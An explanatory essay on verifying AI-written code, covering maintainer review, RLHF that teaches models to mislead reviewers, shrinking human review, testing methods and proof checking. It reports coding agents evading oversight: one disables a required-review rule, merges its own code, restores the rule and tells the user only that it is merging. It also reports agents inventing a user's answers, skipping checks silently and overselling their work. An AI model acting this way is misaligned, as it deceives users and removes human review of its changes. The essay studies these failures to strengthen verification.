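The function now gives the right fee for every order. But if the shop raises the threshold to €60 and a developer changes only the second condition, €50 orders will still ship free and €60 orders will cost €5. A maintainer, who is responsible for a project's code, would probably ask for the single condition `total >= 50` instead, though no test of the current behaviour would show a need for that change.

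METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often maintainers turn down code that passes its tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project's main code) or request changes. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. METR did not tell them which patches were human-written.

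The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. Security labels are similarly uncertain, since the two engineers agreed on only 66% of RiskyPy programs.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower when graded by maintainers than by tests (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the human-written ones.

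The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. METR charts these reasons for each model but gives no total for functional faults. The studies that re-examined accepted SWE-bench patches found about 8–20% of them wrong. If METR's sample was similar, functional faults would explain at most a third of the rejections, and most of the rest would concern quality. This estimate is rough because the studies covered different patches and a maintainer may notice faults that extra tests miss.

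But many of the rejected patches needed more than polish. METR also counted a patch as successful if a maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests.

The reasons for rejection also changed between models. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its rejected patches had only quality problems instead of failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models did.

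The experiment favoured the models in some ways, since METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests and asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches themselves. It also put the models at a disadvantage. The maintainers may have recognised some human patches, which were already part of their projects, and the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, whereas human contributors usually do. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept. The experiment measured first drafts of small changes, as the human patches changed only about 17 lines on average. In an earlier METR study, where its own researchers reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks, the average was over 500 lines.

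METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check, it found an exception on only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit and Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests suggest that SWE-bench's tests reject correct code more often than this, but METR had not chosen the patches for its check at random. If the assumption is wrong, the true gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than METR's figure.

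### Programs that win approval

METR's models were not trained to win these maintainers' approval, but a model trained to win human approval might learn to write code whose faults people overlook. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. If people rate some wrong answers highly, this training can make such answers more common.

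Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long texts and on programming problems. They had too few human ratings of the programs to train a model to predict those ratings. In a pilot study, reviewers often relied on a few simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the generator for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, defined as those that the most programs had passed before this training.

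This reward was a reasonable stand-in for human approval. It correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The full test suite, which averaged 34 tests per problem, correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at only 0.49.

Wen and colleagues trained Deepseek-Coder-7B to imitate correct solutions before applying reinforcement learning. Ten students with Python experience judged programs the model wrote before and after the reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had written each one. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

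| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that reviewers approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of programs that reviewers approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the model was trained, although the share that were correct barely changed. The share of incorrect programs that reviewers caught fell from about 70% to 52%. The second comparison uses only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the drop.

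A lack of effort can't explain the extra mistakes on the later programs either. The students spent slightly longer on those programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the later programs, though with so few reviewers the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Before the training, incorrect programs usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but afterwards they could pass all three to five. For one problem, the later program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite, while the earlier program passed 58.3% of the full suite but often failed the reviewer's first test. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers found them harder to read and relied more on testing. They contained fewer of the conspicuous mistakes that reviewers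 tended to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

This generator and its reviewers were adversarially misaligned, because the changes that raised its reward also made its errors harder for people to see. The experiment gives no evidence that the model intended this. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe of the model's internal activity. This kind of probe almost perfectly identifies flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to insert flaws when it sees a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment. A detector for deliberate deceit may therefore miss errors that arose because training selected for higher reward.

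When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the generator for passing the full test suite, its programs became more correct and reviewers' false approvals rose far less. The main cause was therefore the weak reward, not reinforcement learning in general. Their experiment on answering questions about texts is closer to training on human approval, because one of its rewards came from a model trained on people's judgements. In that experiment, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

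The programming experiment used student reviewers, contest-style problems and a small model that is now old. The students had to judge whether each program was correct, however hard it was to follow. A maintainer can reject tangled code without finding a bug in it, so maintainers applying the quality standards that lowered the models' scores in METR's study might reject some programs like these.

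Later work suggests that training on human feedback may correct behaviour only in the settings it covers. Rogero describes Anthropic's research on models that learned to hack their training environments and then misbehaved more widely. Training on human feedback stopped the misbehaviour in casual chats but not in more complex tasks.

Wen and colleagues cite *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that people overlook subtle errors. In that experiment, which predates coding agents, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The result does not show how well an independent reviewer would do now, because participants were judging code they had helped to write, and the model was much weaker than today's.

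### More changes than people can read

The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment had up to ten minutes for each program. Reviewers at work may not have enough time for all the changes they receive. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

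By the end, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of those pull requests as AI-authored. AI tools probably did not cause the whole increase. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that adopting and continuing to use the tools had multiplied output by about 1.46.

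The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The next table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
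| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, so the figures don't show how many of these changes went unread.

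The decline in reviewers' attention seems to have affected all code, not AI-authored changes in particular. AI-authored changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell by roughly half from early 2024, including on pull requests with no sign of AI use. AI-assisted pull requests were typically less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted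 for it. The drop in comments may mean that reviewers read less carefully, or that automated tools now catch the small mistakes reviewers used to point out.

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to about 84%. But the best model reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* found only about a third of known defects. Adding an AI reviewer also doesn't necessarily relieve the human ones. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-assisted code. The interviews suggest that a growing workload leads people to adopt AI review, so heavy users may report more difficulty even if the tools help. Someone also has to check the AI's comments, and one reviewer described opening the line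 that a comment referred to and reaching their own conclusion.

### Why flat revert rates are weak evidence

If less human review had let many more bugs through, one might expect developers to undo more changes. He and colleagues found no such rise. The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, while acknowledging that reverts miss many defects. A simple formula shows how much a steady rate could conceal:

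revert rate ≈ d × f × u

Here, d is the share of merged changes that are defective, f is the share of those defects that somebody finds in time to count, and u is the share of found defects that the team handles by undoing the change instead of patching it. Very different values can produce the same rate:

| Invented case | Defective (d) | Found (f) | Undone (u) | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
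| Before AI tools | 10% | 40% | 50% | 2% |
| Quality falls | 20% | 25% | 40% | 2% |
| Quality improves | 5% | 80% | 50% | 2% |

The second case could easily arise when AI writes most of the code. Faults in the newest changes have had little time to appear, and people may find fewer of them if they read less of the code. An agent can also write a patch in minutes, so a team has less reason to undo the whole change. In the third case, better monitoring finds a larger share of a smaller number of defects. A rising revert rate would be just as ambiguous, because it could come from worse code, better detection or a new policy of undoing changes at the first sign of trouble.

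The merge rate is no more informative. He and colleagues call it essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The rise could mean that more changes were poor or that developers were more willing to abandon changes that had taken little effort. The merge rate can also stay high while quality falls if reviewers become more lenient.

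Bug fixes could be a better signal. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The data can't show whether developers were repairing faults in new AI-generated code or using AI to work through old bugs. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within two weeks than to open a new feature. But this comparison misses fixes by colleagues and bugs that take longer to appear.

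Counts of reported bugs are ambiguous in the same way. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the software company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% more time on review and had 9% more bugs. If the bug and pull request counts cover the same work, there were about 45% fewer bugs per pull request. The code may have been better, or people may have found a smaller share of its bugs.

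Researchers could test this more directly by giving reviewers random samples of changes merged before and after the adoption of AI tools, with enough time to examine them and without saying which period each change came from. This would reveal defects that had not yet caused visible trouble, though even careful reviewers would miss some.

### When agents weaken the review

Review can also fail because an agent skips it or gives the reviewer false information. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) looked for both in 8,600 real coding sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and Transluce's own work. It defines *overselling* as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and *monitor evasion* as weakening a check on the work without permission.

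Claude Opus 5 judged each session by written rules that Transluce had revised by hand. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then wrote the strongest argument it could against each severe verdict before deciding whether to overturn it. People reviewed the disagreements and adjusted the rules.

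Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Rogero's "nearly 2%" therefore applies to each behaviour separately. The share of sessions with at least one of them is between 1.9% (if every session with severe overselling also had severe evasion) and 3.7% (if no session had both).

In one severe case, a project required a reviewer's approval before anyone could merge a change. An agent switched this requirement off, merged its own work, and switched it back on. It told the user only that it was merging. The unreviewed code was then deployed automatically. In another case, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a faulty tool that returned only empty answers. The agent invented the answers and saved them as the user's decisions, in a file that other agents would rely on. The user noticed only because they couldn't remember being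 asked.

In many less severe cases, a person can still catch the problem. One agent skipped the automatic checks that normally run before a change is saved, then opened a pull request without mentioning it. Transluce did not count this as severe because a reviewer still had to approve the change, but that reviewer might have assumed the checks had passed.

In their working notes, the agents often explained severe evasion as a practical way to save time on a small change. This is different from hiding a known bug, but it can have the same effect on the reviewer, because an agent that wrongly considers a change harmless may skip the review that would have revealed its mistake.

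These rates could be too low or too high for ordinary use. Transluce counted a case as severe only when the transcript alone gave strong evidence, and its judge had trouble with misleading omissions, which can be seen only by checking the whole session. On the other hand, some users seemed to accept that an agent was skipping the usual process. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules.

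The evasion rate also depends on how many sessions have a check to evade. If only a quarter did, a rate of 1.9% across all sessions would mean 7.6% of the sessions where evasion was possible. Some evasion is easy to prevent. The agent that switched off the approval requirement could do so only because it had permission to change the project's settings, which most coding tasks don't require.

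## Which checks are hardest to satisfy without being right?

Reviewers who don't have time to read every change can still decide what an automatic check should require. Much of the wrong code in the earlier studies passed because the tests covered few inputs, or because the expected answers came from the code itself. Property-based, metamorphic and differential testing can check code on any number of new inputs without an expected answer for each, and mutation testing measures how many faults a set of tests can catch. A formal proof covers every input, but it proves only the property that somebody wrote down.

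### Three ways to test a sorting function

Suppose a developer asks a generator for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and gets this:

```python
def sort_list(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

Converting the list to a set removes repeated numbers, so the function turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. It still passes any test on a list without repeats, such as [3, 1, 2].

In property-based testing, the developer writes rules that the output must satisfy for every input, and a tool checks them on hundreds of random lists. Two rules are enough to define sorting for plain numbers:

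- Each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it.
- The output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

For any input, only one list satisfies both rules. If the developer writes only the first rule, the faulty function passes every time, and so does a function that always returns an empty list.

Some of the random lists must also expose the fault. If each list has ten numbers between 1 and 100, about 37% of the lists contain a repeat, and the tool finds the fault almost at once. If the numbers range up to a million, only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, and a run of 1,000 lists has a 4% chance of finding the fault. Many tools therefore favour small, repeated and extreme values.

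Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs for related inputs, as in the earlier database check that split products into three groups. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for any of them. For example, shuffling a list should not change the sorted result. The faulty function passes that test but fails one that joins a list to itself. Every number should then appear twice as often in the result, but the function returns [1, 2] for both [2, 1] and [2, 1, 2, 1]. A function that always returns an empty list passes both tests, because every number appears zero times in each result. Metamorphic tests check only how a program's outputs relate to each other, so they can miss a program that is consistently wrong.

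In differential testing, the developer runs the new function and a trusted one on the same inputs and looks for differences. The trusted function can be slow if it is easy to understand:

```python
def slow_sort(items):
    rest = list(items)
    result = []
    while rest:
        smallest = min(rest)
        rest.remove(smallest)
        result.append(smallest)
    return result
```

This method misses mistakes that both programs share, and Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often share them. It also raises false alarms when a specification allows several right answers. For example, if two orders have the same price and the specification doesn't fix which comes first, two correct functions can give different results. Finally, the generator must not have access to the trusted program's answers, or it can store them, as Codex did in SpecBench.

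Here is how three faulty functions would do on random lists of up to 100 small numbers:

| Check | Drops repeats | Always returns an empty list | Leaves lists of over 1,000 numbers unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is in order | passes | passes | passes |
| Output has the same numbers as the input | fails | fails | passes |
| Shuffling the input changes nothing | passes | passes | passes |
| Joining the list to itself doubles every count | fails | passes | passes |
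| Output matches `slow_sort` | fails | fails | passes |

All the checks miss the third fault because none of the lists is long enough to trigger it, just as the tests of Java's binary search never used a large enough array.

### Grading the tests

Mutation testing looks for such gaps by planting faults in a program that works. Each altered copy is a mutant, and the suite's mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. A tester could plant these four faults in `slow_sort`:

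| Planted fault | Test on [3, 1, 2] | Test on [2, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the largest number instead of the smallest | catches it | catches it |
| Stops when one number is left | catches it | catches it |
| Skips numbers that are already in the result | misses it | catches it |
| Works on the caller's own list instead of a copy | misses it | misses it |

With only the first test, the mutation score is 50%, and adding the second raises it to 75%. The last mutant returns the right list but empties the one the caller passed in. A test has to check the original list after the call to catch it.

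Some mutants survive because they aren't faulty. Replacing `while rest` with `while len(rest) > 0` doesn't change what the function does, so no test should reject it. Somebody may have to read the surviving mutants to tell which ones matter. A high score can also mislead if the planted faults are unlike the real ones. A suite could catch all four mutants in the table and still miss a function that fails only on long lists.

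Simple changes to a correct program may also be too easy to catch, so Yu, Cao and colleagues used plausible but wrong patches from a language model to strengthen SWE-bench Verified's tests.

A test that fails every program also catches every mutant, which was the apparent loophole in ZeroCoder's reward. The tests must therefore first pass on a program known to be correct.

### Random tests of Anthropic's C compiler

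Anthropic's C compiler, de Moura's example of overfitting, shows how differently one program can score on fixed test suites and random tests. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write it using Claude Opus 4.6. He put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback, because an agent working alone will solve the wrong problem if its verifier is not nearly perfect. The finished compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including a demanding one from GCC, the established open-source compiler.

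Carlini also used a form of differential testing during development. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all got stuck on the same bug, and a failed build did not show which file was responsible. The test software therefore compiled a random selection of files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the selected files were probably fine; otherwise, the software recompiled some of them with GCC to narrow down the fault. Some files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for faulty pairs.

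In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers on random C programs generated by a tool called Csmith. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed or silently produced a wrong program from valid code. People wrote those compilers, so it would be unfair to expect Anthropic's compiler to be perfect.

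Csmith generates programs without calculating their correct output, so testers compile each one with two compilers, or with two settings of the same compiler, and compare the results. A later tool, YARPGen, calculates the correct output as it generates the program. Regehr (2026) recounts an early report on the compiler's GitHub page that the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

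John Regehr, whose research group made both tools, then ran YARPGen against the compiler in a loop. Whenever the compiler mistranslated a program, he used another tool to shrink it to a few lines that still triggered the error. He then asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug and add a regression test. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs revealed no further errors, although Regehr had used only YARPGen to find the bugs.

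The Csmith run is especially good evidence that the fixes were real. Codex could have passed each regression test by adding a special case for that one short program, but this would not have helped with new programs from a different tool. If 200,000 random tests find no failures, the failure rate on such programs is probably below one in 67,000 (with 95% confidence).

This limit applies only to the kinds of program the two tools generate. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson modified Csmith and found seven new miscompilations in recent versions of GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler that intensive testing with the original tool could not find. Because Csmith and YARPGen are designed to generate only valid programs, they were also unlikely to expose the main weakness that SpecBench found in Anthropic's compiler, its failure to reject invalid programs.

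The 11 bugs were basic. In C, for example, negating the unsigned 32-bit number 8 gives 4,294,967,288, because unsigned numbers wrap around instead of going below zero, but the compiler could treat the result as −8. Regehr compares the bugs to the mistakes of someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully, and doubts that his group ever found one like them in GCC. In mature compilers, random testers mostly find bugs in the optimiser, the part that rewrites programs to run faster.

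Codex also made one bad repair in response to a shortened test program that contained undefined behaviour, for which the C standard allows any result. Two correct compilers can disagree about such a program, so the difference between them was a false alarm. Regehr noticed and discarded the repair. An unsupervised generator that had to make the compilers agree might have kept it.

Independent users found that the compiler usually produced right answers, but they also found faults that a check of the answers would miss. For *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, a user wrote small programs by hand and compared the results from the two compilers. In *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), a test of unusual floating-point values gave identical output from both, down to the last digit. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports on larger programs:

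| Test | GCC | Anthropic's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel: C files compiled | 2,844 | 2,844 |
| Linux kernel: errors when linking the files into one program | 0 | 40,784 |
| SQLite: query results | reference | identical |
| SQLite: running time without optimisation | 10.3 seconds | 2 hours 6 minutes |

The SQLite queries would pass any differential test that compared only their results, even though the program ran more than 700 times slower. The failed kernel build is harder to interpret because Carlini reports a working kernel from a different set-up.

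### Did the compiler hard-code values to pass its tests?

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura claims that the Claude C compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite and will not generalise. He may have based this on a review by Chris Lattner, the creator of the LLVM compiler project, whom de Moura quotes elsewhere in the essay. In that review, *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner judged that several design choices suggested optimisation for passing tests. For example, he wrote that the compiler appeared to hard-code whatever its tests needed from system headers (the files that declare a computer's standard functions and types) instead of parsing them (quoted on the link page *The Claude C compiler*, 2026).

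On the day of release, users found that the compiler could not compile the "hello world" program given in its own instructions on some recent Linux systems. In *Fix #1*, GitHub user figitaki (2026) traced the failure to a fixed list of folders where the compiler looked for certain headers. The list covered GCC versions 10 to 14, but the affected systems had version 15 or later.

So the compiler did contain hard-coded values that made it fail outside the environment where the agents had built it, but they were file locations, not test answers. The error message also pointed to line 34 of the system header `stdio.h`, so the compiler must have been reading that header. The hand-written tests support this, because the compiler expanded the headers of one short program into 3,361 lines.

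The compiler may contain other hard-coding. The README in one copy of the project, *CCC*, describes a built-in list of type names that the parser needs because the compiler does not process system headers. The owner of that copy may have added this passage, and its explanation conflicts with the error message. Such a list could still hide a weakness in the parser, but it would not supply the output of any test program.

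A compiler that relied on stored answers would fail on new programs, as Codex's table of outputs did in SpecBench. Anthropic's compiler passed most of SpecBench's held-out tests and translated most of the first random programs correctly. Regehr notes that the compiler could easily have been too specialised to its original tests for a small set of repairs to make it work on C in general. However, 11 fixes were enough for the kinds of program he tested.

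The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than de Moura's. The agents fitted the compiler to the programs and machines they had, and neglected what the tests didn't measure, such as speed and the rejection of invalid code. None of these reviews found stored test answers in the compiler, and the prediction that it would not generalise was largely wrong.

### What a proof adds

Random testing always leaves some inputs untried. A proof can cover them all, and a different sorting function shows how:

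```python
def insert(x, ordered):
    if not ordered or x <= ordered[0]:
        return [x] + ordered
    return [ordered[0]] + insert(x, ordered[1:])

def sort_list(items):
    if not items:
        return []
    return insert(items[0], sort_list(items[1:]))
```

The function sorts everything after the first number, then inserts the first number where it belongs. The specification consists of the two rules from property-based testing, that the output is in order and that it has the same numbers as the input. The proof has three steps:

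- If a list is in order, `insert` returns a list that is also in order and contains the old numbers plus x.
- An empty list is already sorted.
- If `sort_list` works for every list of n numbers, it works for every list of n + 1, because it sorts the last n and then inserts the first.

The second step covers length 0, and the third then covers length 1, length 2 and so on without end. Together they rule out faults in lists of more than 1,000 numbers, which the random tests could miss.

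In a system such as Lean, the developer states the specification in a formal language, and a person or a model writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. De Moura says that a suitable kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code, few enough for people to audit, and that independent versions in other languages can check each other. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the kernel will reject every failed attempt, even if a model makes thousands.

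Dafny and Verus, two other verification systems, leave much of the proof to an automatic solver. This saves work, but users have to trust a larger program. De Moura also objects that such solvers often give a model little information about why a proof failed, and that updating the solver can break proofs that used to work.

Even a valid proof applies only to a mathematical description of the program. In that description, a function can call itself any number of times. Python normally stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls, so the real `sort_list` would crash on a list of 1,000 numbers despite the proof. To rule this out, the proof would have to account for Python's limit. Extending it to the compiler and the processor would make the guarantee more complete, but also make the specification longer and harder for people to check.

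### Can a proof be gamed?

De Moura claims that "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs. He illustrates the power of proof with an experiment by Kim Morrison, who works at the organisation that develops Lean. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved, among other things, that

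decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and for any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte). Claude chose the size limit to make the proof easier, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

The proof rules out any loss or corruption of data within the size limit, including in cases nobody would think to test. Testing could not establish this, because there are 256^100 possible inputs of exactly 100 bytes.

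But these two functions satisfy the same equation:

```python
def compress(data, level):
    return data

def decompress(data):
    return data
```

If a library's compress and decompress functions both leave the data unchanged, decompressing always returns the original. This is trivial to prove for inputs of any size, so checking only that decompression returns the original can't show that a library compresses anything.

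Claude did not do this, and the existing tests would probably have exposed it. A subtler mistake could also satisfy the equation. A file in zlib format ends with a four-byte checksum, which programs use to detect damage. Suppose `compress` writes those bytes in reverse order and `decompress` also reads them in reverse. The two mistakes cancel out, so the theorem still holds, but other programs would reject the files. Differential testing would find this quickly by using the original zlib to open files from the new version, and the new version to open files from the original.

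De Moura describes the theorem as covering the full zlib format. However, the format enters the equation only through the definitions of the two functions. If both definitions contain the same mistake about the format, proving the equation won't expose it. Evidence that the functions agree with the original library therefore still comes from the existing tests, unless someone also proves that the functions follow an independent description of the format.

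The equation also leaves out how small the compressed data is, how long the program takes, and how it handles a damaged or malicious file that `compress` did not produce. The last matters for security because attackers choose what to send. Each requirement needs its own theorem or test. De Moura makes a similar point about cryptographic code, where developers need a separate proof that the running time doesn't depend on a secret key.

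De Moura's claim is true in a narrow sense. If the kernel is sound and the theorem is the one the developer wanted, no wrong program can have a valid proof. But a wrong program can still pass if the theorem is weaker than the developer thinks. De Moura argues that writing specifications will become the central task of software engineering, so his essay, unlike his slogan, rightly places the burden on the specification.

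### Specifications that wrong programs can satisfy

Even a short specification can be weaker than it looks. Each of these could pass for a description of sorting, but a wrong program satisfies it:

| Specification | Wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Always returns an empty list |
| The output is in order, and every number in it comes from the input | Always returns an empty list |
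| The output is in order and has the same set of numbers as the input | Drops repeats |
| If the program finishes, its output is correct | Never finishes |
| If the list has fewer than zero numbers, the output is correct | Any program at all |

The last specification is vacuous because no list meets its condition. This is harder to notice when the condition combines two requirements from different files that can't both be true. The fault can also be in a definition. A theorem might require the output to have "the same items" as the input, while the definition of "same items" ignores repeats. A developer who read only the theorem would miss this.

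These weaknesses often arise by accident, but they are risky when the same model writes both the specification and the code. A model that derives a specification from the faulty shipping function could prove that an order of exactly €50 costs €5 to ship. The proof would then protect the bug, as tests that models write from faulty code do. A model that can't verify a complicated program may also replace it with a simpler one, prove that one correct and report success, even though the developer was worried about the complicated parts.

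A generator can also leave part of the proof out. Lean, Dafny and Verus let programmers mark a statement as accepted without proof while they work on something else. Programmers can also add axioms, which the system assumes to be true. If an axiom is false, or contradicts another one, the system can prove anything from it, including that a wrong program is correct. The kernel is still working properly, since the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

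Tools can detect most missing steps of this kind. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one that stands in for an unfinished proof, so a developer can reject any theorem with an unexpected entry. Dafny and Verus users can search for unproved assumptions and forbid them. These checks find gaps in the proof but can't detect a weak theorem such as "the output is in order", which may have a complete proof with no suspicious assumptions.

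### How secure are the proof checkers?

Proof engineers disagree about whether today's proof assistants are ready for a generator trained to get proofs accepted. Sceptics point out that the designers of these systems mostly had honest mathematicians and programmers in mind. Developers still find soundness bugs, which make it possible to prove a false statement, and one false statement is enough to prove every other. To make it easier to use, Lean also lets users define new notation and run code while it processes a file. A generator could use these features, which sit outside Lean's kernel, to make a theorem appear to mean something else or to interfere with the software around the kernel.

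Others reply that proof assistants are much closer to withstanding such a generator than test suites are. In their view, the weak points are mainly in the software around Lean's kernel, and better engineering can fix them. The kernel is small and does one well-defined job, whereas developers writing a test suite have to anticipate every kind of mistake. Strengthening a proof checker may therefore be one of the most promising ways to start building a training signal that a model can't easily exploit.

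Lean's developers have since produced a checker called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. The user keeps the official theorem in one file, and the generator supplies its proof in another. Comparator processes the generator's file in a sandbox, confirms that it proves the official theorem using only permitted axioms, and rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel. A generator can't pass by changing the theorem or adding an assumption, but it can still exploit a weakness in the official theorem.

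For that reason, some Lean users write their main theorems themselves, with as little AI help as possible. They may make mistakes, but not ones that a model has shaped to get its own code accepted. In experiments by Wong, Engels and Nanda, monitors with random errors gave better protection than those with systematic errors, which suggests why this could help. The advantage shrinks if developers reuse the same theorem throughout training, because the model can then find the theorem's weakness.

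Even experts make such mistakes, and other experts can miss them. De Moura describes how a team using Veil, a verification tool built on Lean, found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of Rabia, a protocol that lets several computers agree on a result. The inconsistency had gone unnoticed in two separate tools.

Developers can look for weak specifications with mutation testing, as they do for weak test suites. They write several wrong programs, such as one that drops repeats and one that returns an empty list, and check whether the specification rules them out. They should also check that it accepts known correct answers, since a specification that no program can meet would rule out the wrong programs too. For zlib, a developer could try compression and decompression functions that both return their input unchanged. These satisfy the round-trip theorem, so the specification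 needs at least one more requirement, such as that the original zlib can open every compressed file.
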